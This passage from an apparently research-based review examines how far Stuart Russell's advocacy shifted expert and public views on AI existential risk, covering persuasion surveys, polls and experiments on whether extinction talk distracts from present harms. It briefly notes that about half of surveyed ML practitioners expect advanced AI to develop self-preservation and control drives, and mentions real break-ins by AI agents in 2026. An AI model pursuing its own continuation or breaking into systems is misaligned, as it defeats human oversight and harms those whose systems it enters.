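One small experiment comes close to testing how persuasive Russell himself is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and randomly assigned each of them one of four short readings: an excerpt from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", a well-known essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of technology, a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

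Readers found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing of the four, but none of the texts changed their beliefs significantly. Readers shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large change. A five-minute excerpt is also a weak substitute for a book, and some participants may have known the argument already. Still, the result suggests that experts can admire a case for AI risk without changing their minds, which would help explain why Russell was often contradicted despite being widely respected.

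Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. In the survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, more than a decade after Bostrom's paper and five years after *Human Compatible*. Those who knew the term better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

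About half of the participants agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, even though the term for this idea was unfamiliar. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

### What the public worries about

The public was more pessimistic about AI in general than researchers were. In a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, which O'Donovan and colleagues use for comparison, 28% of people thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Only 9% of the researchers thought so. When asked to choose from a list of harms, though, both groups most often picked the same three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

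It is hard to establish a trend in opinion from American polls taken in 2023. Grace and colleagues report that 50% of people in a YouGov poll were concerned about AI replacing jobs, that 68% in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll were concerned about mass unemployment, and that 75% in a Gallup poll expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The differences between these figures don't show that worry rose during the year, because each pollster asked a different question, and expecting fewer jobs is not the same as being worried about it. To show whether opinion has changed, pollsters would have to ask similar samples the same question over several years. The 2023 figures also don't show how people reacted to the incidents of 2026.

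Extinction does not seem to be the most effective subject for a campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for groups that want stronger public engagement with AI policy, concluded that messages about existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation. They attribute this partly to people's reluctance to think about death and partly to the difficulty of relating extinction to their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern more. If that is right, Russell's Reith Lecture on work may have affected more listeners than his two on control.

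Large audiences are poor evidence of persuasion, because people choose which talks to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event, most of whom were already alarmed about AI before it began. The audience's average estimate beforehand of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023.

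### Who or what changed people's minds

Even a clear rise in public concern would have many possible causes besides Russell's advocacy. ChatGPT gave millions of people their first direct experience of a capable AI system. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) treats its release as the simplest explanation for the surge in both AI investment and worry about AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public in 2023, and most of what Russell signed that year had hundreds of other signatories. In 2026 there were also real break-ins by AI agents to report.

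Some staff at the AI companies have also become much more alarming than Russell. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of their estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These individuals chose to speak, so their views are weak evidence of what their colleagues think. Newspaper readers who are frightened by these estimates may never have heard of Russell.

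Surveys can also add to the concern they measure. The New York Times, The Economist, Vox and Politico cited the 2022 AI Impacts survey, which included Russell's argument in its questionnaire. Readers who learned from those articles that researchers saw a 5% chance of catastrophe were responding to a number Russell did not produce, though he may have helped to inspire the survey.

A researcher could measure part of Russell's effect by asking a random half of a large group to listen to one of his lectures, then questioning everyone a month later. This would miss any influence that reached people through others. The Slate Star Codex review of *Human Compatible*, for example, half-jokingly invoked Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, while noting that Russell was only 58. The blogger was telling readers about Russell's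 standing as well as his argument. If Russell mainly made the subject respectable for other people to discuss, researchers using surveys would attribute his most important effect to those people.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of the 2023 letters feared that the success of Russell and his allies would draw attention away from harms that AI was already causing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks this charge into three steps, and evidence for one does not establish the next. Something harmful must be happening, such as a rise in hype or in the influence of technology executives, talk of extinction must be causing it, and it must leave less attention for present harms.

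The best experiments test whether talk of existential risk makes ordinary people less concerned about AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three of them, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first and third used 3,000 and 4,800 Americans, and the second used 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI threatening humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they differed more in content than in tone.

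The table shows how the headlines about extinction changed people's ratings relative to the control group. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| What people rated | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not rated | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not rated | +0.12* |
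| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not rated | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not rated | −0.42* | +0.11* |

Reading about extinction made participants think AI was more capable of causing it. The reading did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, and in the first study slightly increased it. Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

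The only result that supports the critics is the fall of 0.42 in the second study. It narrowly missed significance after correction for testing many hypotheses, and the third study did not reproduce it. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all were false, three or four would have passed the usual 5% test by chance.

The title of their paper is nevertheless stronger than the evidence. Participants were paid volunteers on an online platform who read a few headlines and answered immediately, so the experiments cannot show what years of such coverage would do. They also rated each risk separately, so they could worry more about extinction without worrying less about anything else. A parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings, so days spent on extinction leave fewer for bias, fraud and jobs, unless concern about extinction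 is what persuaded it to hold the hearings.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human traits to AI, makes the same distinction. It accepts the study by Hoes and Gilardi as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented social and environmental harms harder to see.

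According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. One committee's warning does not show how governments in general divided their time. To find that out, researchers would have to compare hearings, staff and budgets before and after 2023, and estimate what would have happened without the letters.

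Shifts in funding are just as hard to trace. Open Philanthropy's grants to CHAI would have reduced funding for research on bias only if the foundation would otherwise have spent the money there, which seems unlikely for a donor so interested in catastrophic risks. A loss of public funding is more plausible, because researchers who study extinction risk may apply for the same grants as those who study discrimination.
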